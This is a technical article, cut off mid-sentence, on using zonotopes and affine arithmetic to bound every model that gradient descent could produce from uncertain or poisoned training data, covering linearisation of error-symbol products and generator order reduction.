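# Zonotopes in certified training: linearisation, order reduction and the growth of error symbols

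## Training on a set of possible datasets, and the zonotopes that represent it

Abstract training computes bounds on every model that a training algorithm could produce from imperfect data. It runs the algorithm once on a whole set of possible datasets and returns a set of models that contains the result of training on each of them. It uses ideas from abstract interpretation, a theory for proving properties of a program without running it on every input. The training algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a model's parameters a small distance in the direction that most reduces its error on the data. The sets are zonotopes, geometric shapes that a computer can store and transform efficiently.

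A small table shows where the difficulty lies. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Models & Predictions Arising from Dirty Data*, fit a linear model that predicts a person's savings from age and income. Four of their nine training records are these:

| Age | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| missing | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| missing | missing | 8,000 to 9,000 |
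| 45 | 90,000 | 12,000 |

The second record lacks an age. The third lacks both age and income, and its label (the value the model should learn to predict) is given only as a range. Each way of filling the gaps and picking a label from the range gives a possible dataset, and training on that dataset gives a possible model. Two of these models are −2855 + 98 × age + 0.1 × income and −3361 + 84 × age + 0.1 × income. For a 20-year-old with an income of 90,000, the first predicts savings of about 8,100 and the second about 7,300.

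The correct filling is unknown, and training on a few more fillings would not show how far apart the predictions can be. The number of possible datasets typically grows exponentially with the number of uncertain records, and it is infinite if even one cell can take any value in an interval. Hu and colleagues use abstract training to compute a range, 7,000 to 8,200, that contains the prediction for this person under every filling.

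### What the bounds are for

Missing values are a common case. An analyst normally fills each gap with a guess, such as the column's mean, and trains on the result. Some models, called *certain models*, minimise the training error however the gaps are filled. *Learning Over Dirty Data with Minimal Repairs* (2025) notes that this definition is restrictive and that such models do not often exist. The analyst therefore usually needs to know how much the guess matters. Hu and colleagues demonstrate this on the health insurance charges of 1,338 people, for a hypothetical user who can tolerate an error of 250 dollars. One person's predicted charge has an interval 590 dollars wide, so the user should not rely on it. Another person's interval is 225 dollars wide, so the user can accept that prediction whatever the missing values were.

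Measurement error leads to the same problem, except that every cell has a value and a tolerance around it. In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the training records within limits that the defender assumes, and the possible datasets are all those the attacker could have produced. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) bounds the set of parameters that gradient-based training can reach under such an attack. It uses that set to derive worst-case figures for the model's performance and for the success of backdoors, which are hidden patterns that trigger an error chosen by the attacker. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker et al., 2025) applies the same kind of bound to machine unlearning, where a model's owner must remove the influence of particular records, and to differential privacy, which limits how much a system's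 output can depend on any one record.

All of these uses need *sound* bounds, meaning that the enclosure leaves out no possible value, although it may include impossible ones. If every model in a sound enclosure classifies an input correctly, then so does every model that the possible datasets could yield. If some model in the enclosure misclassifies the input, the result is inconclusive, because that model may be one of the impossible ones. Sosnin and Wicker use the word *certification* only for methods of this kind, which never confirm a false property but can fail to confirm a true one. The set of all conceivable models is also a sound enclosure but is too loose to be useful, so the quality of a method depends on how tight its enclosures are.

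### Affine forms and zonotopes

Suppose that a missing cell can hold anything from 0 to 10. One can write it as $5 + 5\varepsilon$, where the variable $\varepsilon$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$. Such a variable is an *error symbol*: it stands for one unknown amount of deviation. In general an interval $[a, b]$ becomes its midpoint $(a+b)/2$ plus its half-width $(b-a)/2$ times a new symbol. Hu and colleagues let ages run from 18 to 120 and incomes from 0 to 200,000, so the missing age in the second record becomes $69 + 51\varepsilon_1$, and the third record becomes

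$$(69 + 51\varepsilon_2,\quad 100{,}000 + 100{,}000\,\varepsilon_3,\quad 8{,}500 + 500\,\varepsilon_4).$$

The two missing ages get different symbols because one person's age gives no information about the other's. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 20 degrees with a tolerance of half a degree would become $20 + 0.5\varepsilon$.

An *affine form* is a constant plus a weighted sum of error symbols, with no products of symbols:

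$$\hat{x} = x_0 + x_1\varepsilon_1 + x_2\varepsilon_2 + \dots + x_m\varepsilon_m.$$

Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, proposed computing with such forms. Each term $x_i\varepsilon_i$ can raise or lower the form's value by at most $|x_i|$, and since the symbols vary independently, the terms can all reach their maxima, or all their minima, at once. The form therefore ranges over exactly $[x_0 - r,\ x_0 + r]$, where $r = |x_1| + \dots + |x_m|$.

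Things get more interesting with two quantities that share symbols. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, use this pair:

$$\hat{x} = 20 - 4\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_3 + 3\varepsilon_4, \qquad \hat{y} = 10 - 2\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_4.$$

By the rule above, $x$ lies between 11 and 29 and $y$ between 6 and 14, but the pair $(x, y)$ cannot reach every point of the rectangle formed by these ranges. When $x$ equals 29, $\varepsilon_1$ must be −1 and $\varepsilon_4$ must be 1, so $y$ can only lie between 10 and 12. The reachable pairs fill an eight-sided polygon of area 100 inside the rectangle, which has area 144.

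That polygon is a *zonotope*, the set of points described by a vector of affine forms that share error symbols. If the vector $c$ collects the constants and the matrix $G$ has one column for each symbol, the zonotope is the set of all points $c + G\varepsilon$ with every entry of $\varepsilon$ in $[-1,1]$. Each column is a *generator*, a direction in which the point can move away from the centre $c$. The generators here are $(-4,-2)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,-1)$. The *order* of a zonotope is the number of generators divided by the dimension, here 4/2 = 2. It measures how much a computer has to store and process relative to the size of the problem. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Girard first used zonotopes for this kind of analysis in 2005, on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and Gehr and colleagues brought them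 to neural networks in 2018.

A single zonotope represents all the possible versions of a training set. It has one dimension for every cell, labels included, and in the simplest case one generator for every uncertain cell. The zonotope can include datasets that are not possible. Zonotopes are convex, so if a cell holds either 0 or 10, $5 + 5\varepsilon$ is sound but also admits every value in between. The over-approximation is worse when an attacker may rewrite any three records. Unless the analyst goes through every choice of three, the obvious encoding has to make all the records uncertain at once.

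The older alternative, interval arithmetic, keeps only the two end points of each quantity. If $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, interval subtraction gives $x - x$ the range $[-1 - 1, 1 - (-1)] = [-2, 2]$, although the right answer is 0. The range has to be this wide because interval arithmetic cannot distinguish $x - x$ from the difference of two independent quantities with the same end points. An affine form represents $x$ as $\varepsilon_1$, so the same subtraction gives $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_1 = 0$.

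This is the *dependency problem* of interval arithmetic. It gets worse in long calculations, such as the repeated updates of training, because the overestimation factors of successive steps tend to multiply. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give an example in which repeatedly applying a function quickly takes every starting value towards a constant, about 0.559, while the computed intervals diverge.

### Why sound steps compose

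An *abstract transformer* is the counterpart of an ordinary operation that acts on zonotopes instead of single points. Write $\gamma(Z)$ for the set of points that the zonotope $Z$ describes, and $f(S)$ for the set of results when $f$ acts on each point of a set $S$. A transformer $f^\sharp$ for the operation $f$ is sound if

$$f(\gamma(Z)) \subseteq \gamma(f^\sharp(Z)) \quad \text{for every zonotope } Z.$$

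When $f$ multiplies by a known matrix $W$ and adds a known vector $b$, the transformer is exact. The new centre is $Wc + b$ and the new generator matrix is $WG$. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) states this result in a form that also tracks which symbol is which, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same rule for the affine layers of a network. For other operations the transformer has to approximate, and it covers the error with a *fresh symbol*, a new error symbol independent of all earlier ones.

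Now let a second operation $g$ follow the first. If both transformers are sound, then

$$g(f(\gamma(Z))) \subseteq g(\gamma(f^\sharp(Z))) \subseteq \gamma(g^\sharp(f^\sharp(Z))).$$

The first inclusion holds because enlarging a set never removes points from its image under $g$. The second holds because $g^\sharp$ is sound on $f^\sharp(Z)$. That zonotope may already contain points that no real computation would reach, so the definition requires soundness on every zonotope, not only on those that fit the original data tightly. Repeating the argument gives soundness for any number of steps, but it does not bound the over-approximation, which can accumulate from step to step.

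Rounding on a computer needs the same care. In interval arithmetic, it is enough to round the end points outwards. Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out that in an affine form, rounding the coefficient of a shared symbol is wrong in either direction, because it changes the implied relation to every other quantity that contains the symbol. They fix this by bounding the total rounding error and using the bound as the coefficient of a new symbol.

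### The gradient step of ridge regression

Ridge regression is the simplest model on which one can see the whole procedure, and Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, built their method of abstract training around it. Let $X$ be the matrix of features, with one row for each of $n$ records, $y$ the vector of labels and $w$ the vector of weights that training has to find. The loss is

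$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\lVert Xw - y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the mean squared error of the predictions $Xw$. The second penalises large weights, and the regularisation constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ at each step by

$$w - \eta\left(\frac{2}{n}X^\top(Xw - y) + 2\lambda w\right),$$

or, with the terms in $w$ collected,

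$$\left((1 - 2\eta\lambda)I - \frac{2\eta}{n}X^\top X\right)w + \frac{2\eta}{n}X^\top y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\eta$ is small enough, the steps converge to the weights at which the gradient vanishes, $w = (X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$.

When the features are known and the labels are uncertain, this last formula is a known matrix times $y$, so affine forms in the labels give exact affine forms in the weights. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023), which studies how label errors change the predictions of linear models, also uses the closed form of linear regression to solve its problem exactly. It describes exact solutions as currently impractical even for decision trees. When the features are uncertain, the weights are no longer affine in the uncertainty, because the features enter through $X^\top X$ and its inverse.

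### The link between a model and its dataset

The weights depend on the data, so after the first step their affine forms contain the *data symbols*, the error symbols that stand for uncertainty in the training data. These symbols must be kept, because the set of possible weights alone does not determine the set after the next gradient step. An appendix to *Learning from Uncertain Data* gives an example of two weight vectors that describe the same set of points but give different sets after one gradient step.

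The effect already appears with a single weight. Take one record whose feature is exactly 1 and whose label is $\varepsilon_1$, set $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 1/4$, and the gradient step replaces $w$ by $w - \tfrac{1}{2}(w - y)$. Compare the weights $w = \varepsilon_1$ and $w = -\varepsilon_1$. As sets they are equal, since each covers $[-1, 1]$. One step takes the first to

$$\varepsilon_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_1) = \varepsilon_1,$$

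which still covers $[-1,1]$, and the second to

$$-\varepsilon_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(-\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_1) = 0.$$

In the first case, the weight equals the label in every possible dataset, so the fit is perfect and the step doesn't change the weight. In the second case, the weight is the negative of the label and the step moves it halfway to the label, so the new weight is 0 for every possible label.

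The set that matters is therefore the *joint concretisation* of an uncertain dataset $D$ and uncertain weights $w$, which contains every pair $(D(e), w(e))$ obtained by using the same assignment $e$ of values to the error symbols in both. For $w = \varepsilon_1$ the pairs of label and weight lie on one diagonal of a square, and for $w = -\varepsilon_1$ they lie on the other. Replacing the weight with an unrelated symbol $\varepsilon_2$ is sound in both cases, but the pairs then fill the square, so each dataset is also paired with weights that belong to other datasets. The same requirement applies when Athavale and colleagues run two computations side by side and bound the difference between them. Unless the two zonotopes share their generators, the bound is no better than subtracting one computation's final range from the other's.

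Training is sound if, after any number of steps and for each possible dataset, some assignment of the error symbols yields both that dataset and the weights that training on it would have reached by then. Stolfi and de Figueiredo call the general version of this condition the fundamental invariant of affine arithmetic.

The one-record example also shows how much the link tightens the bounds. If $w$ starts at 0, its affine form after $k$ steps is $(1 - 2^{-k})\varepsilon_1$, which approaches the correct answer $\varepsilon_1$. After ten steps its range is about ±0.999. Interval arithmetic on the same formula gives about ±56.7, because it treats the two occurrences of $w$ as unrelated and so turns a range of $\pm r$ into $\pm(1.5r + 0.5)$ at each step. Writing the step as $\tfrac{1}{2}w + \tfrac{1}{2}y$, so that $w$ occurs only once, would prevent this growth. Such rewriting is not enough when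 the features are uncertain, because the same cells of $X$ occur several times even in the collected form of the gradient step.

Adding affine forms, or multiplying them by known constants, gives another affine form. But the term $X^\top X w$ multiplies uncertain cells by one another and by weights that contain the same data symbols. This produces products such as $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_1^2$, which no affine form can express exactly.

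## Linearisation: enclosing products of error symbols in affine forms

Products of error symbols appear in training as soon as one feature is uncertain. Take the one-record example again, with $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 1/4$, but let the label be exactly 1 and the feature be $x = 1 + 0.2\varepsilon$. The gradient step now replaces $w$ by $w - \tfrac12 x(xw - 1)$. Starting from $w = 0$, the first step gives $\tfrac12 x = 0.5 + 0.1\varepsilon$, which is an affine form. The second gives

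$$x - \tfrac14 x^3 = 0.75 + 0.05\varepsilon - 0.03\varepsilon^2 - 0.002\varepsilon^3.$$

This is a *polynomial zonotope*, which generalises a zonotope by allowing products and powers of error symbols. Each further step would raise the highest power by two. *Linearisation* prevents this by enclosing the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one, with new error symbols in place of the non-linear terms.

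### The non-linear part of the gradient

The same expansion works for any number of records and features. Write $X = X_R + X_S$ and $y = y_R + y_S$, where $X_R$ and $y_R$ hold the constants and $X_S$ and $y_S$ hold the terms with error symbols. The weights have three parts, $w = w_R + w_D + w_N$: the constants, the terms with data symbols, and the terms with fresh symbols from earlier steps. *Learning from Uncertain Data* uses this split to expand the gradient. The part that depends on the data, $X^\top X w - X^\top y$, becomes the sum of these three lines:

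$$\begin{aligned}
\text{constant:}\quad & X_R^\top X_R w_R - X_R^\top y_R\\
\text{linear:}\quad & X_R^\top X_R (w_D + w_N) + (X_R^\top X_S + X_S^\top X_R) w_R - X_S^\top y_R - X_R^\top y_S\\
\text{higher-order:}\quad & (X_R^\top X_S + X_S^\top X_R)(w_D + w_N) + X_S^\top X_S (w_R + w_D + w_N) - X_S^\top y_S
\end{aligned}$$

(The published version lacks the transpose in $X_S^\top y_R$, but the dimensions do not match without it.) The regularisation term $2\lambda w$ adds only constants and linear terms.

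Every higher-order term contains $X_S$. If all the features are certain, $X_S$ is zero and these terms vanish, however uncertain the labels are. The gradient step is then affine in $w$ and $y$, so its transformer is exact. If training starts from known weights, the only new symbols are those that cover rounding. After $k$ steps, the zonotope pairs each possible label vector with exactly the weights that gradient descent reaches on it.

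Uncertain features also reduce precision in practice. *Learning from Uncertain Data* tests a model that predicts the fuel consumption of 392 cars. It counts a prediction as robust if its interval is narrower than 5% of the range of the labels. For a similar amount of uncertainty, fewer predictions were robust when the cars' weights were uncertain than when the labels were. The paper attributes this mainly to linearisation. The comparison alone cannot establish that, because changing a feature may move the trained model further than changing a label, and then even exact intervals would be wider. A comparison with the true range of the test loss, found by enumerating the possible datasets, gives better evidence. The computed range was close to the true one when the uncertainty was small, and the gap widened as the uncertainty grew. Some of that gap may still come from order reduction.

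### Why not keep the polynomials?

One reason to linearise is that the polynomials would otherwise grow with every step. Another is that bounds are much harder to extract from a polynomial than from an affine form. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding the minimum of a polynomial in error symbols is NP-hard, even if every term is a product of just two different symbols. There is therefore probably no algorithm that is fast in every case.

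The proof starts from any network of points and links. Each point $i$ gets an error symbol $\varepsilon_i$, and each link between points $i$ and $j$ gets the term $\tfrac12\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$. The sum of these terms reaches its minimum with every symbol at −1 or 1, and these values sort the points into two groups. A link within a group adds ½ to the sum, and a link between the groups subtracts ½. Minimising the sum therefore means finding the grouping with the fewest links inside the groups, a problem known to be NP-complete.

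### Three rules for replacing products

A linearisation $\mathbf{L}$ maps a polynomial zonotope $z$ to a zonotope that contains it, so that $\gamma(\mathbf{L}(z)) \supseteq \gamma(z)$. Training requires a slightly stronger condition, because the weights have to stay paired with their datasets. For every assignment of values to the old symbols, there must be values of the fresh symbols that make $\mathbf{L}(z)$ equal to $z$. The three rules below all meet this condition.

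The *monomial rule* comes from an appendix to *Learning from Uncertain Data*. A monomial is a product of powers of error symbols, such as $\varepsilon_1^2\varepsilon_2$. The rule gives each non-linear monomial its own fresh symbol and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$c + \sum_{\text{linear}} g_i \varepsilon_i + \sum_{\text{non-linear}} g_j m_j \quad\longrightarrow\quad c + \sum_{\text{linear}} g_i \varepsilon_i + \sum_{\text{non-linear}} g_j \varepsilon'_j.$$

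Here $g_j$ is the vector of coefficients of the monomial $m_j$ across the coordinates. The rule is sound because a product of numbers in $[-1, 1]$ is also in $[-1, 1]$, so $\varepsilon'_j$ can always take the value of $m_j$.

The *product rule* linearises after each multiplication. It belongs to affine arithmetic, and multiplication was among the first operations that Comba and Stolfi worked out for it. The simplest version, which de Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002), in *Affine Arithmetic*, recommend as the easiest to use, is

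$$\hat{x}\hat{y} \quad\longrightarrow\quad x_0y_0 + \sum_i (x_0y_i + y_0x_i)\,\varepsilon_i + r_x r_y\,\varepsilon',$$

where $r_x = \sum_i |x_i|$ and $r_y = \sum_i |y_i|$ are the radii of the two forms. The single fresh symbol covers the whole remainder $(\sum x_i\varepsilon_i)(\sum y_i\varepsilon_i)$, whose factors are at most $r_x$ and $r_y$ in absolute value.

Both of these rules let a square range over $[-1, 1]$, although $\varepsilon^2$ is never negative. Since $\varepsilon^2$ lies in $[0, 1]$, the *square rule* replaces it with $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\varepsilon'$, which halves the radius. Huang and colleagues do this for every monomial whose exponents are all even, such as $\varepsilon_1^2\varepsilon_2^4$, and apply the monomial rule to the others. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) makes the same substitution by replacing $2\varepsilon^2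 - 1$ with a new symbol.

We compare the rules on two quantities that share one symbol, $x = 1 + 0.2\varepsilon$ and $y = 2 - 0.5\varepsilon$. They could be an uncertain feature and a weight that falls as the feature rises. Their product is $2 - 0.1\varepsilon - 0.1\varepsilon^2$, which is largest at $\varepsilon = -\tfrac12$ and smallest at $\varepsilon = 1$.

| Method | Result for $xy$ | Range |
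|---|---|---|
| Exact | $2 - 0.1\varepsilon - 0.1\varepsilon^2$ | 1.8 to 2.025 |
| Interval arithmetic | end points only | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Monomial rule or product rule | $2 - 0.1\varepsilon - 0.1\varepsilon'$ | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Square rule | $1.95 - 0.1\varepsilon - 0.05\varepsilon'$ | 1.8 to 2.1 |

Interval arithmetic does badly because of the dependency problem. All the rules avoid this problem because the linear terms $-0.5\varepsilon$ and $0.4\varepsilon$ mostly cancel before anything is replaced.

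The monomial rule and the product rule agree here because there is only one product of symbols to replace. Stolfi and de Figueiredo work through a larger case:

$$(30 - 4\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2)(20 + 3\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_3) = 600 + 10\varepsilon_1 + 40\varepsilon_2 + 30\varepsilon_3 + (-4\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2)(3\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_3).$$

The factors of the last term have radii 6 and 4, so the product rule replaces it with $24\varepsilon_4$ and gives the range 496 to 704. The monomial rule expands the term into $-12\varepsilon_1^2 + 6\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 - 4\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_3 + 2\varepsilon_2\varepsilon_3$. The coefficients again add up to 24 in absolute value, so the range is the same, but it takes four fresh symbols instead of one. Using the square rule for $\varepsilon_1^2$ lowers the upper end to 692. The exact range is 512 to 675. (Stolfi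 and de Figueiredo give 528 as its lower end, but setting all three symbols to −1 yields 32 × 16 = 512.)

The extra symbols give tighter bounds when terms cancel. In $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2) = \varepsilon_1^2 - \varepsilon_2^2$, both factors have radius 2, so the product rule gives the range ±4. Applying the monomial rule after the mixed terms cancel gives ±2, and the square rule gives the exact range, ±1.

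The monomial rule also helps when the result is a vector. Suppose one weight contains $0.1\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ and another contains $-0.1\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. The monomial rule replaces the product $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ with the same fresh symbol in both weights, so the two terms cancel in a prediction that adds the weights. If each weight comes from a separate multiplication, the product rule gives each its own symbol, and the sum keeps an error of ±0.2.

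### Collecting like monomials first

A program gets these cancellations only if it adds up the coefficients of equal monomials before replacing the monomials. For example, $-2\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^2$ simplifies to $-\varepsilon^2$, which the monomial rule gives a radius of 1. If the program instead replaces each term separately, it gets $-2\varepsilon' + \varepsilon''$, which has a radius of 3 because the two fresh symbols are independent.

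This pattern occurs in training. In the one-record example the best weight is $1/x$, which is close to $1 - 0.2\varepsilon$. For that weight, the higher-order part of $x^2w - x$ is

$$-0.08\varepsilon^2 + 0.04\varepsilon^2 - 0.008\varepsilon^3.$$

The first term comes from $(X_R^\top X_S + X_S^\top X_R)w_D$ and the second from $X_S^\top X_S w_R$. Together they are 0.04 times the expression above, so a program that linearises each matrix product separately triples the radius of the quadratic part. We should expect some cancellation of this sort near the optimum, because a feature above its midpoint goes with a weight below its midpoint there.

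*Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (2020) calls a representation *regular* only if no two generators have the same exponents, meaning that like monomials have already been collected. To benefit fully from collecting them, the program has to expand the whole gradient before it linearises, which produces a larger intermediate polynomial. Affine arithmetic avoids that polynomial by linearising after every multiplication, but it can then no longer collect the squares.

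Collecting like terms does not always give a tight enclosure, because the rules treat different monomials as unrelated even when they share symbols. For example, the polynomial $8\varepsilon^4 - 8\varepsilon^2 + 1$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$. The square rule, with separate fresh symbols for $\varepsilon^4$ and $\varepsilon^2$, encloses it in $[-7, 9]$, which is eight times as wide. This ratio can be arbitrarily large for polynomials of higher degree, and Huang and colleagues identify the unbounded error of such enclosures as a weakness of the standard algorithms for polynomial zonotopes.

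### How the error depends on the amount of uncertainty

The fresh symbol's coefficient in the product rule, $r_x r_y$, bounds the error of one multiplication and is quadratic in the radii. If every uncertainty shrinks by a factor $t$, this coefficient shrinks by $t^2$, while the linear coefficients shrink only by $t$. Halving both uncertainties in the worked product reduces the coefficient of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.05 and that of the fresh symbol from 0.1 to 0.025. Products of three symbols, such as those in $X_S^\top X_S w_D$, shrink even faster.

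The excess width of interval arithmetic, by contrast, is generally linear in the radius when the factors are correlated. De Figueiredo and Stolfi illustrate this with $(10 + x)(10 - x)$ for $x$ between $-u$ and $u$. The exact range has width $u^2$. Affine arithmetic gives $2u^2$ and interval arithmetic $40u$. At $u = 2$ these widths are 4, 8 and 80, and at $u = 0.2$ they are 0.04, 0.08 and 8. (The square rule would be exact, because the product is $100 - u^2\varepsilon^2$.)

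This is reassuring for measurement error, where the radii are small. A missing value is a different matter, since its radius is half the width of everything the cell could hold. The missing age in the savings table was $69 + 51\varepsilon$, and its square, which enters the diagonal of $X^\top X$, is

$$4761 + 7038\varepsilon + 2601\varepsilon^2.$$

The true range is 324 to 14,400. The monomial rule gives −4,878 to 14,400, and even the square rule gives −2,277 to 14,400, so both ranges include negative values, which a square cannot take. Interval arithmetic with a special case for squares gives the exact range. De Figueiredo and Stolfi likewise list squares among the cases where naive implementations of affine arithmetic overestimate. A single missing age among many known ones does little harm, because the diagonal entry also contains the squares of all the known ages, but the danger grows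 with the share of records missing an age.

### Width now and correlation later

Linearisation loses information because the enclosure is usually wider than the set it replaces, and because the new symbol has no recorded link to the symbols it came from. In the worked product, $\varepsilon'$ stands for a function of $\varepsilon$, but as Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out, every later operation treats it as an independent source of variation. Suppose a later step adds $0.1\varepsilon^2$ to $xy$. The true result is $2 - 0.1\varepsilon$, with a width of 0.2. If the square rule linearises $xy$ and the added term separately, the width is 0.4, because the two replacements for $\varepsilon^2$ no longer cancel.

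Reducing one loss can increase the other. The form $1.9125 + 0.1125\varepsilon'$ gives the exact range of $xy$, 1.8 to 2.025, which is tighter than the range of the square rule's $1.95 - 0.1\varepsilon - 0.05\varepsilon'$, but it drops $\varepsilon$. If the next step adds $0.1\varepsilon$, the true result $2 - 0.1\varepsilon^2$ lies between 1.9 and 2. The square rule's form gives exactly that range, whereas the form without $\varepsilon$ gives 1.7 to 2.125.

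Implementers must therefore choose what to minimise. The *Chebyshev* approximation is the affine function with the smallest maximum error, which minimises the fresh symbol's coefficient. For $\varepsilon^2$ on $[-1, 1]$ it coincides with the square rule. The *minimum-range* approximation makes the resulting interval as narrow as possible and, according to de Figueiredo and Stolfi, preserves signs. For the missing age it gives $7362 + 1836\varepsilon + 5202\varepsilon'$, whose range is exactly 324 to 14,400, but its fresh symbol's coefficient is four times that of the square rule. Since gradient descent combines the weights with the same data at every step, the Chebyshev approximation seems the more natural default for training, although negative squares are a drawback.

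Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, give a sharper example from program analysis. A function takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and returns $x + 1$ if $x$ is at least 0 and $x - 1$ otherwise. One way to enclose the possible pairs of input and output is $(\varepsilon_1,\ \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the input's own symbol. Another zonotope fits inside this one and has half its area, but it uses new symbols, unrelated to $\varepsilon_1$, for both coordinates. If the program then subtracts the original input from the output, the larger zonotope gives $\varepsilon_2$, which ranges over $[-1, 1]$, while the smaller one gives the wider range $[-3, 3]$.

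Goubault and Putot conclude that containment is the wrong way to compare zonotopes when the relation to the inputs matters. They replace it with a stricter order in which the input symbols keep their meaning. Abstract training also needs such an order, with data symbols in place of input symbols.

### Lagrange remainders for other functions

The three rules need a polynomial gradient, which ridge regression has. Logistic regression, which predicts a probability, has a gradient that contains the exponential function, and there is no finite list of monomials to replace. A more general method comes from reachability analysis, which computes every state that a physical system could reach from a set of starting states. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2008), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, approximate each component $f_i$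 of the system's dynamics near a point $z^*$ by its first-order Taylor expansion, and then bound the error:

$$f_i(z) = f_i(z^*) + \nabla f_i(z^*)^\top (z - z^*) + \tfrac12 (z - z^*)^\top J_i(\xi)\,(z - z^*).$$

The last term is the *Lagrange remainder*. $J_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and $\xi$ is some unknown point between $z^*$ and $z$. For a zonotope with centre $c$ and generators $g_j$, the remainder is at most

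$$\tfrac12\,\gamma^\top \max|J_i|\,\gamma, \qquad \gamma = |c - z^*| + \sum_j |g_j|$$

in absolute value, where interval arithmetic supplies the largest possible absolute value of each second derivative. Expanding around the centre, $z^* = c$, makes the bound as small as possible. Althoff and colleagues study systems in continuous time, so they have to estimate where the centre of the next stretch of states will be. In gradient descent the current zonotope's centre is known before each step.

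For a product of two variables, the Lagrange bound is the same as the one from the product rule. The only non-zero second derivative of $xy$ is the mixed one, which equals 1, so the bound is $\tfrac12(r_xr_y + r_yr_x) = r_xr_y$. With three factors the Lagrange bound is slightly looser, because the second derivatives vary and the bound uses their worst-case values. In the second training step of the one-record example, the higher-order terms add up to at most 0.032, and the Lagrange bound is 0.036.

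For strongly curved functions the difference can be much larger. Stolfi and de Figueiredo enclose $\sqrt{x}$ for $x = 1 + 0.75\varepsilon$, which ranges from 0.25 to 1.75. The Chebyshev approximation has an error of about 0.047. The Lagrange bound for the expansion around 1 is 0.5625, twelve times as large, because the square root curves most sharply at 0.25 and the bound uses that curvature for the whole range. However, the Lagrange remainder can be computed mechanically for any number of variables, whereas a Chebyshev approximation has to be worked out for each function.

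Althoff and colleagues add the error to the linearised system as an extra uncertain input, with a separate interval for each dimension. Earlier work used one bound for all dimensions, which inflated the result in directions where the true error was small. Like the product rule, separate intervals still discard any relation between the errors in different dimensions. The method requires second derivatives. Some activation functions in neural networks, such as $\max(0, x)$, have a kink where these do not exist, so they need different enclosures.

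## Order reduction: replacing many generators by a few

Linearisation keeps the weights affine, but every gradient step adds fresh symbols, which the next step multiplies by the data symbols. Suppose there are ten records with one uncertain feature each, known labels, and weights that start at zero. The first step creates no products. Under the monomial rule, the second step creates 155 fresh symbols, 55 for products of the form $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ (squares included) and 100 for products of the form $\varepsilon_i^2\varepsilon_j$. In each later step, every existing fresh symbol $\nu$ remains and also appears in ten products $\nu\varepsilon_i$ and ten products $\nu\varepsilon_i^2$, so it becomes 21 symbols, and the step adds another 155. The total is 3,410 after the third step, 71,765 after the fourth and about 1.5 million after the fifth.

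The product rule adds fewer symbols. If the program first computes the errors $Xw - y$ and then multiplies them by $X^\top$, it adds about 20 new symbols per step, one for each multiplication of an uncertain cell by another uncertain quantity. That still makes about 20,000 symbols after 1,000 steps, and each further step has to process all of them.

*Order reduction* encloses a zonotope in another with fewer generators. Soundness requires the reduction $\mathbf{R}$ to satisfy $\gamma(\mathbf{R}(Z)) \supseteq \gamma(Z)$ for every zonotope $Z$. A training program applies the reduction after linearisation, at the end of each gradient step.

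### Boxing

The simplest reduction is *boxing*, which replaces a group of generators by the axis-parallel box around them. In $d$ dimensions it has three steps:

1. Choose $m$ generators $g_1, \dots, g_m$.
2. For each coordinate $i$, add up the absolute values of their entries: $s_i = |g_1[i]| + \dots + |g_m[i]|$.
3. Delete the $m$ generators with their symbols, and add the term $s_i\varepsilon'_i$ to each coordinate $i$, where $\varepsilon'_1, \dots, \varepsilon'_d$ are fresh symbols.

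This is sound because the deleted terms together contribute between $-s_i$ and $s_i$ to coordinate $i$, and $\varepsilon'_i$ can take the value that reproduces this contribution. The symbols outside the group keep their values and coefficients.

Boxing $m$ generators in $d$ dimensions replaces their $m$ error symbols with $d$ new ones, so the total falls whenever $m$ is greater than $d$. In two dimensions, merging two generators leaves the total unchanged, merging three reduces it by one, and merging 1,000 reduces it by 998. For a linear model, $d$ is the number of weights.

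The eight-sided polygon from the first section has generators $(-4,-2)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,-1)$. Boxing the last three gives $s = (5, 2)$, so the new zonotope has generators $(-4,-2)$, $(5,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The area of a two-dimensional zonotope is four times the sum of $|g[1]h[2] - g[2]h[1]|$ over all pairs of generators $g$ and $h$. This reduction therefore raises the area from 100 to 112. Boxing all four generators gives the surrounding rectangle, with area 144.

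### What a box forgets

The loss is much larger when generators are long and nearly parallel. Suppose that two weights, measured from their centres, are

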